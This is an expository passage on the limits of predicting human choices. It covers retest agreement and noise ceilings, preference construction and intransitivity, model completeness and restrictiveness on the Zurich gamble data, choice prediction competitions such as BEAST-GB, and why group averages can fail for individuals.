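If everyone in an evenly split group chooses at random, half should switch when asked again, whereas nobody should if each person has a fixed preference. Kovalenko and colleagues found that the formula described the general pattern well, but fewer people switched than it predicted, especially on evenly split questions. We would expect this if people both differ from each other and vary from one occasion to the next. Both populations in the earlier coin-toss example are therefore too simple to describe real people.

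### The best accuracy that retest agreement allows

Retest agreement puts limits on the noise ceiling, the best accuracy that any forecaster could reach with given information. Suppose a person picks her likelier option with probability m each time, which makes m the best possible accuracy, and her two choices are independent. She repeats her choice if she picks the likelier option twice or the other option twice, which happens with probability

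m² + (1 − m)².

Let d = 2m − 1, so that d is 0 if she is equally likely to choose either option and 1 if her choice is certain. The best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, and her chance of repeating the choice is (1 + d²)/2.

Now take many questions, with different values of d, and let a be the average agreement. The average of d² must be 2a − 1. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the average of d is at least 2a − 1. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √(2a − 1). Hence the best possible accuracy lies between

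a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

| Retest agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 66% | 78% |
| 71% | 71% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

When a person repeats 75% of her choices on a retest, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is 75% if half of her choices are certain and the other half are coin tosses. The ceiling is about 85% if she picks her likelier option 85% of the time on every question. We can't tell from retest agreement alone which of these is closer to the truth.

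A forecaster who predicts that people will repeat their last answer has an accuracy of exactly a. To do better, the forecaster needs to know which answer each person usually gives. In the second case, a forecaster who predicts the most common of a person's three earlier answers to the same question would be right 81% of the time. This is one reason to ask each question more than twice.

In Kovalenko and colleagues' data, people repeated 71% of their choices, so the ceiling on prediction accuracy is between 71% and 82%. The researchers fitted two models to each person's choices in the first session and used them to predict the choices in the second. Cumulative prospect theory, combined with the logit choice rule, predicted 73% of the choices correctly. *Quantum decision theory* predicted 74%. This theory borrows mathematics from quantum physics but doesn't assume that the chooser is a quantum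 device. The version tested adds a term to the choice probability that mostly captures an aversion to large losses.

Kovalenko and colleagues attribute the small gain to the randomness of choice. They calculated from their fitted model's probabilities that forecasts should be right about 75% of the time on average, close to the 74% they observed. This calculation is partly circular, because any regularity in a person's behaviour that the model misses shows up as randomness in those probabilities. The limits based on retest agreement don't depend on any theory of how people value gambles, and they allow for up to eight points of improvement.

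Models may have even more room for improvement on the data from Sifar and Srivastava. The researchers fitted two standard models to one session and used them to predict individual choices in the other. Kappa was between 0.08 and 0.14, well below the 0.32 from predicting that people would repeat their earlier answers. Both models made the same prediction for everyone on a given question.

### When the limits are wrong

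The calculation assumes that a person's choice probability stays the same and that her first choice has no influence on her second. The second assumption fails when she remembers her first choice and repeats it. Suppose someone has no preference between two options and picks one at random. A week later, half the time she remembers her answer and repeats it, and otherwise she picks at random again. Her retest agreement is 75%, but nobody could have predicted her first answer with better than 50% accuracy. Long gaps between sessions and reordered questions reduce this problem.

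Learning can instead lower retest agreement. A person who always gambles in the first session, decides this was foolish, and never gambles in the second has a retest agreement of zero. But a forecaster who knew when the person changed their mind could still predict every choice.

Changing moods affect choices the way a good or bad night's sleep does in the coin-toss example, so the calculated ceiling applies only to forecasters who know nothing about the person's mood. If both sessions fall in the same cheerful week, a moody person will look more predictable than she is over a year.

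### Is the variation noise?

Some people change their answers on purpose. In a 2017 experiment by the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, subjects answered some questions about gambles three times in a row. They were told about the repetition in advance, so forgetting could hardly explain a change of answer. About seven in ten subjects changed their answer to at least one of these questions, mainly when neither option was clearly better. Some subjects also paid a small fee to let a coin decide between two options.

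This is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. The experimenters paid for one randomly selected question, so a person who picked A twice and B once had in effect chosen a lottery with a two-thirds chance of getting A. If q is the chance of getting A, expected utility theory values that lottery at

q·U(A) + (1 − q)·U(B),

which can't be higher than the utility of the better option. Somebody who prefers A should therefore pick it all three times. People might mix because they want to hedge, because they are unsure of their own tastes, or because they would regret committing to the wrong option.

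People who deliberately mix their choices also violate the assumption that those choices are independent. Someone who always alternates between A and B never gives the same answer twice in a row, so her retest agreement is zero, but a forecaster who noticed the pattern could predict every choice.

Variation can also help people learn about their options. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, combined data on 1,392 people who played a game with two slot machines. In each round, players first made four compulsory plays, which gave them some information about what each machine paid. They then had either one free choice or six. With six, trying the machine that looked worse might teach them something they could use in later choices. People's first free choice was more variable in these longer rounds, and followed the observed payoffs less closely.

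Luo and colleagues tested whether this extra variation had a pattern that the standard model, a logit rule with three adjustable numbers, was too simple to detect. They trained several kinds of neural network, which can represent far more complicated patterns, and the networks fitted the choices better. When also given the player's identity, the networks correctly predicted about 82% of first free choices in the short rounds, but only about 76% in the long ones. A gap was already present in each person's first round, and adding information from earlier rounds did not remove it. Within the long rounds, choices became more predictable as fewer remained, which suggests that people vary their choices more when there is more to gain from exploring.

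These results are evidence that a better formula would not eliminate the extra variation. They are weaker evidence that the variation is truly random, as the paper's title claims. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their networks had no data on where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting, or how alert or bored they were. Any of this information might have made the choices more predictable.

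### Are preferences constructed when people are asked?

All of this assumes that a person has preferences before anyone asks about them. Some psychologists argue that people partly construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. If so, a different question about the same options can produce a different preference.

The best-known evidence comes from *preference reversals*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Suppose one bet has an 80% chance of paying $10 and another has a 10% chance of paying $80. Many people choose the first bet when they have to pick one, but put a higher cash value on the second. One explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price, and more on the chance of winning when they choose. If so, no single value for each bet can predict both answers.

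Random errors can produce some of the same pattern. For example, people who all prefer the safer of two bets might choose it 90% of the time but, because pricing is harder, give it the higher price only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, 36% of people will choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher, while only 6% will do the reverse, even though nobody's preference has changed.

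*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* examines how much of the evidence such noise could explain. It compares the share of people who choose the safer option with the share who price it higher, using 323 earlier experiments and 424 comparisons from two recent papers. As studies usually find, the first share was larger in most cases, roughly 70% to 80%. But even under the paper's strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent comparisons were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

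The paper's more powerful tests use choices and prices from the same people, and assume that both preferences and noise follow a bell curve. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the recent data, though a rejection could also mean that the bell-curve assumption is wrong. Choosing made people look more cautious than pricing in about half of the groupings and less cautious in the rest. The way of asking therefore seems to matter, but the classic experiments seem to be poor evidence for a general rule about how.

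People can also fail to notice when they are given something they didn't choose, an effect called *choice blindness*. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

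This shows that people's explanations can be unreliable even when they sound sensible. It is weaker evidence that people had no preference, since they may have had a mild one and paid little attention to the photograph they received. In a later study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose again between the same faces. People had become more likely to pick a face they wrongly believed they had chosen before, which suggests that asking about a preference and giving false feedback on it can change the next answer.

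Different measures of risk-taking also give different results for the same person. In 2017 Andreas Pedroni and colleagues compared six behavioural methods of measuring risk preference in 1,507 adults. Some methods had people choose between gambles, while another had them pump up a virtual balloon that earned more money as it grew but might burst. A person who was cautious on one task was often not cautious on another, and the best-fitting parameters of cumulative prospect theory also differed between tasks. The researchers suggested that people may construct their risk preferences in response to each task, since they seemed to use different strategies on different tasks.

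In a companion paper, also from 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues found more stability. They used 39 measures from the same large group, including questionnaires about willingness to take risks and reports of what participants did in daily life. The behavioural tasks were only weakly related to the questionnaires. But the questionnaire answers had enough in common for the researchers to identify a general risk trait, which was also related to real activities such as smoking. When 109 participants returned after six months, their scores on this trait were highly stable.

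Averaging is one reason a trait can be stable while single answers vary. If two single answers correlate at only 0.3, the averages of two sets of ten such answers will correlate at 0.81, provided all the answers measure the same thing. Averaging cannot explain the whole difference, because many of the behavioural tasks also combined repeated choices. Questionnaire results may also be stable because people repeat the same opinion of how adventurous they are, although the link with smoking suggests that the trait reflects more than self-image. Still, knowing someone's general tendency to take risks helps only a little in predicting whether they will accept a particular gamble.

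### Do preferences go in circles?

Most models of choice require preferences to be *transitive*, so that anybody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If each option has one fixed value, preferences can't form a circle, because A can't be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. In 1955 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes tried to measure how much seven music students valued classical records, using gambles with the records as prizes. According to Moscati, the students made enough intransitive choices to weaken the significance of the experiment.

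An occasional circle proves little, because random errors can cause one. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, and picks the better option in each pair 80% of the time. If her errors are independent, she will choose in a circle 16% of the times she answers all three questions.

In 1969 Amos Tversky looked for circular preferences that noise could not explain. He used five gambles whose chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, so they looked almost the same for neighbouring gambles but obviously different for the first and last. A person might therefore choose the larger prize between neighbours but the better odds between the first and last. Tversky selected eight students who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session and asked them about every pair 20 times.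 Most of them favoured the larger prize in neighbouring pairs but the better odds at the extremes, so their preferences formed a circle.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in 2011 that circular majorities can come from a person whose preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose her ranking is A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although she never has a circular preference on any one day. If she always chooses according to some transitive ranking, her choice probabilities must satisfy

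P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

In this example the left side is exactly 1, so the condition holds. If she made each of the same circular choices 80% of the time, the left side would be 1.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce her choices. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with updated prizes and applied conditions of this kind. Preferences that change but stay transitive could account for the choices of nearly all of their 18 participants.

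The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied that circular preferences may not show up in choice probabilities for separate pairs. If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A on half of all days, and the reverse on the others, her preferences are always circular. Yet she chooses each option in each pair half the time, which satisfies the condition. Researchers can detect the circular pattern only by comparing her answers to different questions on the same occasion. Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that repeated answers are independent. The 2011 results therefore weaken Tversky's evidence for circular preferences but do not rule out such preferences.

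## How accurate are the best models of choice between gambles?

Since people don't always repeat their own choices, the fair test of a model is how close it comes to the best prediction its information allows. Fudenberg and colleagues measure this with *completeness*:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − irreducible error).

A model scores 0% if it does no better than the naive guess and 100% if it predicts as well as its information allows. For gambles, the lookup table that estimates the irreducible error uses the average answer other people gave to each gamble as its prediction.

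### Complete, but often wrong about individuals

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. For each of 50 gambles with two possible outcomes, the students stated the sure amount they considered equivalent to it. The models used only the two amounts and their probabilities. The naive guess was that people value a gamble at its average payoff.

One of these gambles offered a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs and otherwise nothing, so its average payoff was 19 francs. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) reports that the students valued it at 15.16 francs on average, with answers ranging from 1 to 20 and a standard deviation of 4.26. The best single prediction for everybody is therefore 15.16, which has a mean squared error of about 18.1. The naive guess of 19 has an error of about 32.9. A model that predicted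 15.50 would have an error of about 18.3, so it would be 99% complete on this gamble but still typically miss a student's answer by more than four francs.

Across all 50 gambles, the results were as follows. The typical miss is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in francs | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 10.2 | 0% |
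| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 10.0 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 8.2 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 8.1 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes 35% of the naive guess's error, which is nearly all that any model with the same information could remove. Its error exceeds the lookup table's by 1.8, which is roughly the squared distance between the theory's predictions and the group's average answers. The theory therefore typically misses the group's average valuation by a little over one franc, and a single student's by about eight.

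Completeness can also be low when the error looks small. In another experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to imitate eight flips of a fair coin, and collected 21,975 sequences. The task for the models was to forecast the chance that the eighth flip was heads, given the first seven. Always forecasting 50% has a squared error of 0.25. The best existing model, which assumes that people avoid repeating recent outcomes, had an error of 0.2492, while the lookup table reached 0.2441. The model was therefore only 14% complete. (The paper's introduction gives 24%, but its table gives 14%, which matches the errors.)

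A much simpler rule, a table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips, did better and was 59% complete. Better formulas could therefore still greatly improve predictions of these sequences. On the Zurich gambles, a better formula would add almost nothing, and substantial progress requires new information, such as facts about the person.

In a further test, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five gambles, then predicted each group's answers to the other 45 separately. The lookup table's error fell to 55.45, about 15% lower than before, although the earlier test used a slightly different set of gambles. Prospect theory's error fell to 57.14, which made it 96% complete. It predicted individuals noticeably better, but its completeness hardly changed because the benchmark improved too.

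Completeness also depends on which problems the experimenters choose. A standard model of how people play unfamiliar games was 67% to 68% complete on two sets of games, but 97% complete on a set in which one move had a much higher average payoff against an opponent who moved at random. The Zurich result applies to gambles with two outcomes, and prospect theory may do worse on more complicated ones.

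### Could the model have fitted anything?

A model might be nearly complete because it describes people correctly, or because its formula can bend to fit almost any set of answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, proposed a measure called *restrictiveness* to tell these explanations apart. They generate random valuations that no real person gave, subject only to basic rules, such as that a better gamble can't be worth less. They then fit the model to these invented valuations and see how well it does. In the form that Fudenberg and his co-authors now use,

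restrictiveness = average error of the model on invented data / average error of a naive rule on the same data.

A model scores 0 if it can fit anything that obeys the basic rules, and 1 if it rules out so much that it fits invented data no better than the naive rule does.

Prospect theory is quite flexible. Liang's (2025) review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives its restrictiveness as 0.28 for gambles with two outcomes, which means the theory removed about 72% of the naive rule's error on data that did not describe real people. Its success on two-outcome gambles is therefore weak evidence that people distort probabilities in the way it claims. Liang adds that the theory becomes more restrictive as the number of possible outcomes grows, so a good fit to more complicated gambles would be better evidence.

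Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, found that much of this flexibility is unnecessary. They tested a version of prospect theory with three adjustable numbers on the 25 Zurich gambles that involved only gains. The first number sets how the value of money curves, the second sets how sharply the probability weights curve, and the third raises or lowers the weight on the larger prize. On invented data, the full version had a restrictiveness of 0.123. Fixing the third number raised this to 0.584 and left completeness on the real answers almost unchanged. The smaller model rules out much more and still predicts nearly as well, so its success is better evidence that the theory captures something real about the average valuation.

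The same paper tested two procedures in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the data and wrote a program to predict further valuations. In the first, the model wrote the program without running any code. In the second, it worked as an agent that could run code for up to 20 rounds before answering. Both programs were about 99% complete on the real answers, but the first procedure had a restrictiveness of 0.328 and the second only 0.025.

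The difference came from the formulas each used. On invented data, the first procedure used formulas from the same family as prospect theory 92% of the time, and the agent only 10% of the time. On the real answers, both always used that family, possibly because its formulas suit human answers. But the Zurich data are public, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out, so the language model may have been trained on them.

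A flexible model did not necessarily predict well. One automated system that searched through machine-learning programs was very flexible, with a restrictiveness of only 0.044, but it was 74% complete, well below the simpler version of prospect theory.

Einsiedler ran a stricter test of how well a theory predicts before anybody fits it to the data. She drew values for prospect theory's adjustable numbers at random from a range based on published estimates, and scored the resulting predictions on the Zurich gain gambles. On average, they achieved 66% of the completeness that the theory achieved when fitted to those data. Expected utility theory kept 85% of its fitted completeness, which was lower than prospect theory's. *Disappointment aversion*, a theory in which people usually give the better prize less weight than its probability, kept only 3%.

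About a third of prospect theory's success on these data therefore depended on fitting the theory to them. That fraction may be too high, because Einsiedler scored each random draw separately, and averaging the predictions from many draws would do at least as well under squared error. On the other hand, the published estimates include some from the Zurich study itself, which would tend to make the fraction too low, but these have little influence among 812 estimates from 166 papers.

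Restrictiveness matters more for explanation than for prediction. If a flexible formula predicts new answers well, a forecaster can use it for similar gambles without knowing why it works. But a researcher who wants to conclude from the formula's fit that people distort probabilities needs to know whether it could also have fitted people who don't distort them.

### The choice prediction competitions

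In the main Zurich test, the training data included other people's answers to the test gambles. Predicting answers to new gambles is harder, because there are no such answers to draw on. Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and colleagues have organised open competitions in this task. In the first, which used data from 2015, the best entries were versions of BEAST, the model in which people combine average payoffs with a few imagined outcomes. Machine-learning methods without any psychological theory did poorly.

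*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the second competition, held in 2018. Entrants received data on 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. In each problem, people chose between the same two gambles 25 times. They got no feedback on their first five choices, but after each later choice they saw what both gambles had paid. Some gambles had as many as ten outcomes, and in some problems the description of one gamble left out the probabilities.

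The task was to predict the choice rate in each block of five choices. Entrants had to submit their programs before they saw the new problems. Of the 20 models submitted, 19 used some psychological theory, and seven of these combined it with machine learning.

The winner, BEAST-GB, was one of the seven. It uses *gradient boosting*, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. As inputs, it takes a description of the two gambles and simple comparisons between them, such as the difference in average payoff. It also takes BEAST's own forecast and quantities based on the ideas behind BEAST, such as how often one gamble would pay more than the other.

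BEAST-GB scored 23.7 *equivalent observations*, a unit that Erev and colleagues introduced in 2007. This means that the model's forecast for a new problem was about as accurate as the average of 24 people's answers to that problem.

To see how accurate that is, suppose 70% of people would accept a gamble that they face only once. The average of n people's answers has an expected squared distance from the true choice rate of

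0.7 × 0.3 / n.

With n at 23.7, this is 0.0089, so the forecast typically misses the choice rate by about nine percentage points. (Shares over five choices vary less than single choices, so the same score in the competition corresponds to a smaller miss.) Using the forecast to predict one randomly chosen person's choice would give an expected squared error of 0.219, compared with 0.210 for a forecaster who knew the choice rate exactly. A perfect forecast of the group would therefore reduce the winning model's error for one person by only about 4%.

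In a 2024 revision of their paper, Plonsky and colleagues also report that BEAST-GB was 92.6% complete in the competition. Removing BEAST's forecast from the model's inputs more than doubled its mean squared error but lowered its completeness only to 82.8%. Completeness fell so little because they measured it against random guessing, which is so inaccurate that even a mediocre model removes most of that error. The Zurich study used a more accurate naive guess as its baseline, so its 95% for prospect theory is not directly comparable with the figures for BEAST-GB.

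Plonsky and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the competition problems that had stated probabilities and no feedback. The machine-learning model was 90% complete when its inputs included BEAST's forecast, and 67% complete when they included a forecast from cumulative prospect theory instead, even though the researchers had fitted prospect theory, but not BEAST, to this kind of problem. So a theory that is nearly complete for valuations of simple gambles can leave much unexplained when people choose between more varied ones.

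### More than 13,000 gambles

Joshua Peterson and colleagues asked whether machine learning would still need psychological theory if it had far more data. For a 2021 study they collected choices on more than 13,000 problems, a data set known as *choices13k*. As Liang explains, they had neural networks learn the curves for utility and probability weights from the data instead of assuming particular formulas. A network that learned both curves predicted slightly better than one that learned only utility, and it also predicted better than the usual formulas for prospect theory. Their more flexible networks could let the value of one gamble depend on the other.

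Plonsky and colleagues then tested BEAST-GB on nearly 10,000 of these problems. Trained on only 176 of them, it had a mean squared error of 0.0111, about the same as the 0.0113 of one of Peterson's best networks, which was trained on about 9,000. With all the training data, BEAST-GB's error fell to 0.0084, and including BEAST's forecast as an input made little difference. Theory was therefore most useful when data were scarce, as they usually are when predicting responses to a new policy after a small trial.

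The claim that BEAST-GB captures 96% of the predictable variation in human choice comes from this last result. The exact figure is 96.2%, and it refers to variation in choice rates on problems from choices13k, not to the share of individual choices the model predicts correctly. An error of 0.0084 means that the predictions typically miss the observed choice rate by about nine percentage points, though some of that is sampling noise in the observed rates.

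A model that is accurate on one large data set also may not be accurate on others. In 2024 Tobias Thomas, Dominik Straub and colleagues compared models across several data sets and found that networks trained on choices13k predicted the others poorly. When one gamble was plainly better, the choice rates in choices13k were consistently closer to 50% than in the other data. The researchers suspected that the online participants had chosen more noisily. To test this, they added noise to a network trained on laboratory data, and it predicted choices13k better than any other model that had not been trained on it. The networks trained on choices13k had apparently learned both how people evaluate gambles and how these particular participants behaved.

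Similarly, Liang describes a comparison by Isaiah Andrews and colleagues in which general machine-learning methods predicted better than economic models within one set of data, but worse when applied to another. The economic models predicted better when the new data contained different gambles. A formula with a few psychological assumptions still makes a definite prediction about an unfamiliar gamble, whereas a flexible method has to extrapolate from the patterns it found in the original data.

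BEAST-GB seems to combine some of the strengths of both. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their paper, reports that the model also predicts well in experiments unlike those it was trained on. In a separate collection of experiments, it predicted choices better than dozens of existing behavioural models, even though BEAST alone did poorly there.

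### Predicting one person

The 2018 competition had a second track, for predicting individuals. The organisers picked 30 people at random and hid each person's choices on five problems. Entrants could see the person's 25 choices on each of 25 other problems, and how at least 90 other people had chosen on each of the five. Entrants had to predict, for each of the five problems, how often the person chose a given option in each block of five choices.

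The simplest forecast was that each person would choose like the average of the other people who faced the same problem. None of the 12 entries beat this forecast, and the winning entry averaged other people's choices in almost the same way. The organisers had also tried many statistical methods, and had drawn on psychological knowledge based on BEAST, without improving much on the simple forecast.

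The competition shows that it is hard to use somebody's choices on some gambles to better predict their choices on others, but not that individual differences are useless for prediction. The test covered only 150 combinations of person and problem, so a small advantage would have been hard to detect. In the Zurich data, five answers per person were enough to improve predictions of the rest. One possible reason for the difference is that a valuation shows how much somebody likes a gamble, whereas a choice shows only which of two gambles they prefer.

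The table puts the group and individual results side by side. It includes Kovalenko and colleagues' retest experiment in Berlin.

| Data | Score for the group | Score for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich valuations, prospect theory | Misses the average valuation by a little over 1 franc | Misses one person's valuation by about 8 francs |
| 2018 competition, best entries | As accurate as the average of about 24 people; 92.6% complete | No better than predicting the average person |
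| choices13k, BEAST-GB | 96.2% complete; misses the observed choice rate by about 9 percentage points | – |
| Berlin choices, prospect theory | – | 73% of choices correct, against a ceiling between 71% and 82% |

The model reached 73% after using each person's first answer to every question it had to predict, so it might do worse on gambles a person has never seen.

A theory can also describe the average person fairly well but fail for individuals. Einsiedler fitted expected utility theory and disappointment aversion to the Zurich data. Both described the average student moderately well, but for individual students they did worse than a predictor that knew nothing about the person. Of the theories she tested, prospect theory did best for both individuals and the average.

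Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia made a much wider comparison in *The wisdom of model crowds* (2022). They tested how well 58 models of risky choice predicted individuals' choices in 19 existing data sets, with more than 800 participants. Combining the predictions of many models worked better than relying on single models. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes, because some cancel out. The result suggests that the models capture different parts of how people choose, and that none captures everything the others do.

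Which model best predicts individuals also depends on whether the forecaster has any data about them. Agassi and Plonsky re-analysed this comparison and found that the ranking changes when the models predict people whose answers were not used to fit them. This makes sense, because a model with several adjustable numbers may do well mainly by being fitted to a person's earlier choices. For a stranger, it has to use typical values, so its accuracy depends on how well it describes people in general. An insurer might therefore need one model to predict the choices of new customers and another for customers with ten years of records.

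## Why can a rule that holds on average fail for one person or one act?

Prospect theory's prediction is typically off by about one franc for the Zurich students' average valuation of a gamble, but by about eight for a single student's valuation. Part of that gap arises because people answer the same question differently on different days, and part from averaging itself. A rule that holds on average can fail in a particular case because it averages over people or acts that differ, or because the person belongs to several groups with different averages.

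### Averaging over people

In 1835 the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet described an *average man*, with the average height, weight and even tendency to commit crimes. French crime figures barely changed from year to year, although each crime seemed to depend on somebody's free decision. Quetelet treated the average man as the true type of a nation, and he treated individual differences much as astronomers treat errors in measuring a star's position.

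The mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot argued in 1843 that a man with all the average measurements might be impossible, just as the average of several right-angled triangles is not usually right-angled. For example, triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 are both right-angled, but a triangle with their average sides, 4, 8 and 9, is not, because 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81.

The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that a group's learning curve may similarly describe none of its members. Suppose 1,000 people are learning which of two buttons wins a prize. Each person guesses until she notices the rule, and is always right from then on. After every trial, anybody who is still guessing has a 20% chance of noticing it. The expected share of correct answers on trial n is

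1 − 0.5 × 0.8^(n−1).

| Trial | Share still guessing | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 51% | 74% |
| 7 | 26% | 87% |
| 11 | 11% | 95% |

The group improves smoothly, even though individuals don't get better gradually. On trial 4, about half of the people have a 50% chance of being right and the rest are certain to be right, so the group average is 74% although nobody has a 74% chance.

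Individual records can distinguish sudden from gradual learning. A gradual learner who makes a mistake on trial 10 still has a 95% chance of being right on trial 11. A sudden learner who makes the same mistake was still guessing, so her chance of being right on trial 11 is only 60%.

Estes still considered group curves useful. Researchers can work out which group curve a theory of individual learning implies, and reject the theory if the observed curve looks different. Some curves also keep their shape when averaged. If everyone improves along a straight line, the group average does too.

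A long dispute about practice turned on this problem. People get faster at a task as they practise, and researchers have mainly used two formulas to describe how their average time falls:

power: time = α + β·N^(−r)

exponential: time = α + β·e^(−rN)

Here N is the number of practice trials, α is the time the person eventually approaches, β sets how much slower she starts, and r is her learning rate. In the exponential formula, each trial removes a fixed proportion of the time she could still save. In the power formula, that proportion shrinks as she practises.

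Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, recount how the power formula became a "law". In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom averaged each of 15 data sets over participants, and the power formula fitted all 15 better than the exponential formula did. But averaging can produce this result even if every learner follows the exponential formula. Suppose a fast learner removes 50% of her excess time in each practice session and a slow learner removes 10%, starting from the same excess. Their average excess falls by 30% in the first session, 12% in the sixth and 10% in the eleventh. The average falls by a smaller percentage each time because the fast learner soon has almost no excess left to remove, even though each learner's own rate stays the same.

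In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted the power law and the exponential formula separately to each person and condition in 17 data sets. The exponential formula fitted better in most cases, so they proposed abandoning the power law. However, the exponential might have fitted better only because it was more flexible. The three later joined Nathan Evans to reanalyse the data with a method that takes flexibility into account. In a clear majority of tasks, the best formula was an exponential with a delay, in which people learn slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

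Averaging can mislead researchers about choices as well. If each person chooses consistently but different people value a gamble differently, a researcher who fits a single logit curve to their pooled choices will mistake the differences between people for noise.

A group's average response can even be the opposite of most members' responses. If 30% of participants rate one act two points worse than another, and 70% rate it half a point better, the group rates it a quarter of a point worse on average. According to *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, psychologists who claim "participants judged X as morally worse than Y" often fail to report how many participants did so.

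### Differences between people and changes within a person

Experienced typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, so across people, speed goes with accuracy. But any one typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. The pattern across typists therefore can't be used to predict how one typist's accuracy will change when they type faster.

A process is *ergodic* if a snapshot of many people and a long record of one person have the same statistical properties, such as averages, spreads and correlations. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives two conditions for this. The process must be *stationary*, meaning its properties don't change over time, and *homogeneous*, meaning they are the same for everybody. Learning violates the first condition, and lasting differences between people violate the second. Peter Molenaar, who brought the term into psychology from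 thermodynamics, argued in 2004 that psychology was therefore incomplete without the study of individuals over time.

In an example invented by Hamaker and Schuurman, the second condition fails just because people who are generally more anxious also drink more. A drink makes everybody equally less anxious, but a survey on a single evening would find that people who drank more were more anxious. Similarly, even if richer people take more risks, a pay rise might not make a particular person bolder.

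*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) tests how closely the two kinds of correlation agree in six existing data sets. Five contain repeated reports of moods and symptoms, and one contains heart and breathing measurements. The paper calculates each correlation within each person across occasions, then across people on single occasions. The table shows three of its nine comparisons, with the standard deviation of the correlations in brackets.

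| Correlation between | Within one person, average | Across people, average |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Fear and avoiding activities | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Positive and negative feelings, in people with personality disorders | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |

The averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons. In all nine, the correlations varied more between people than between group snapshots, with a spread 2.09 to 4 times as wide (2.84 times on average).

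That ratio can mislead because every snapshot in a comparison drew on the same people. The narrow spread across snapshots shows that the group's correlation was stable over time, not that its members were alike. A more informative test is whether individuals differed by more than chance. In the fear data, each person answered about 130 times, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.08 if the answers were independent. The actual spread was 0.23, or 0.21 after Fisher and colleagues removed the influence of earlier answers on later ones, so most of it seems to reflect real differences between people. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that fear and avoidance were negatively correlated in a small portion of individuals.

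Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that this condition is too strict. For example, patients with different blood pressures are not homogeneous, so they fail the condition. But if a drug lowers everybody's blood pressure by ten points, its average effect is also its effect on each patient. People need only be alike in the respect that the forecast uses.

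### Averaging over acts

Even a correct description of a person can fail to predict a particular act. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and scores on different tests correlated at about 0.23 on average. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed this and many other studies and concluded that trait scores rarely correlated above 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation.

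A correlation of 0.30 helps little with a single forecast. If both scores follow a bell curve, a guess based on the trait score about whether a person will behave more or less boldly than average will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists relied too heavily on single acts. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. Records from two days were often weakly correlated, but averages over many days correlated strongly, in many cases above 0.80. This pattern held for behaviour that others could observe as well as for people's ratings of themselves.

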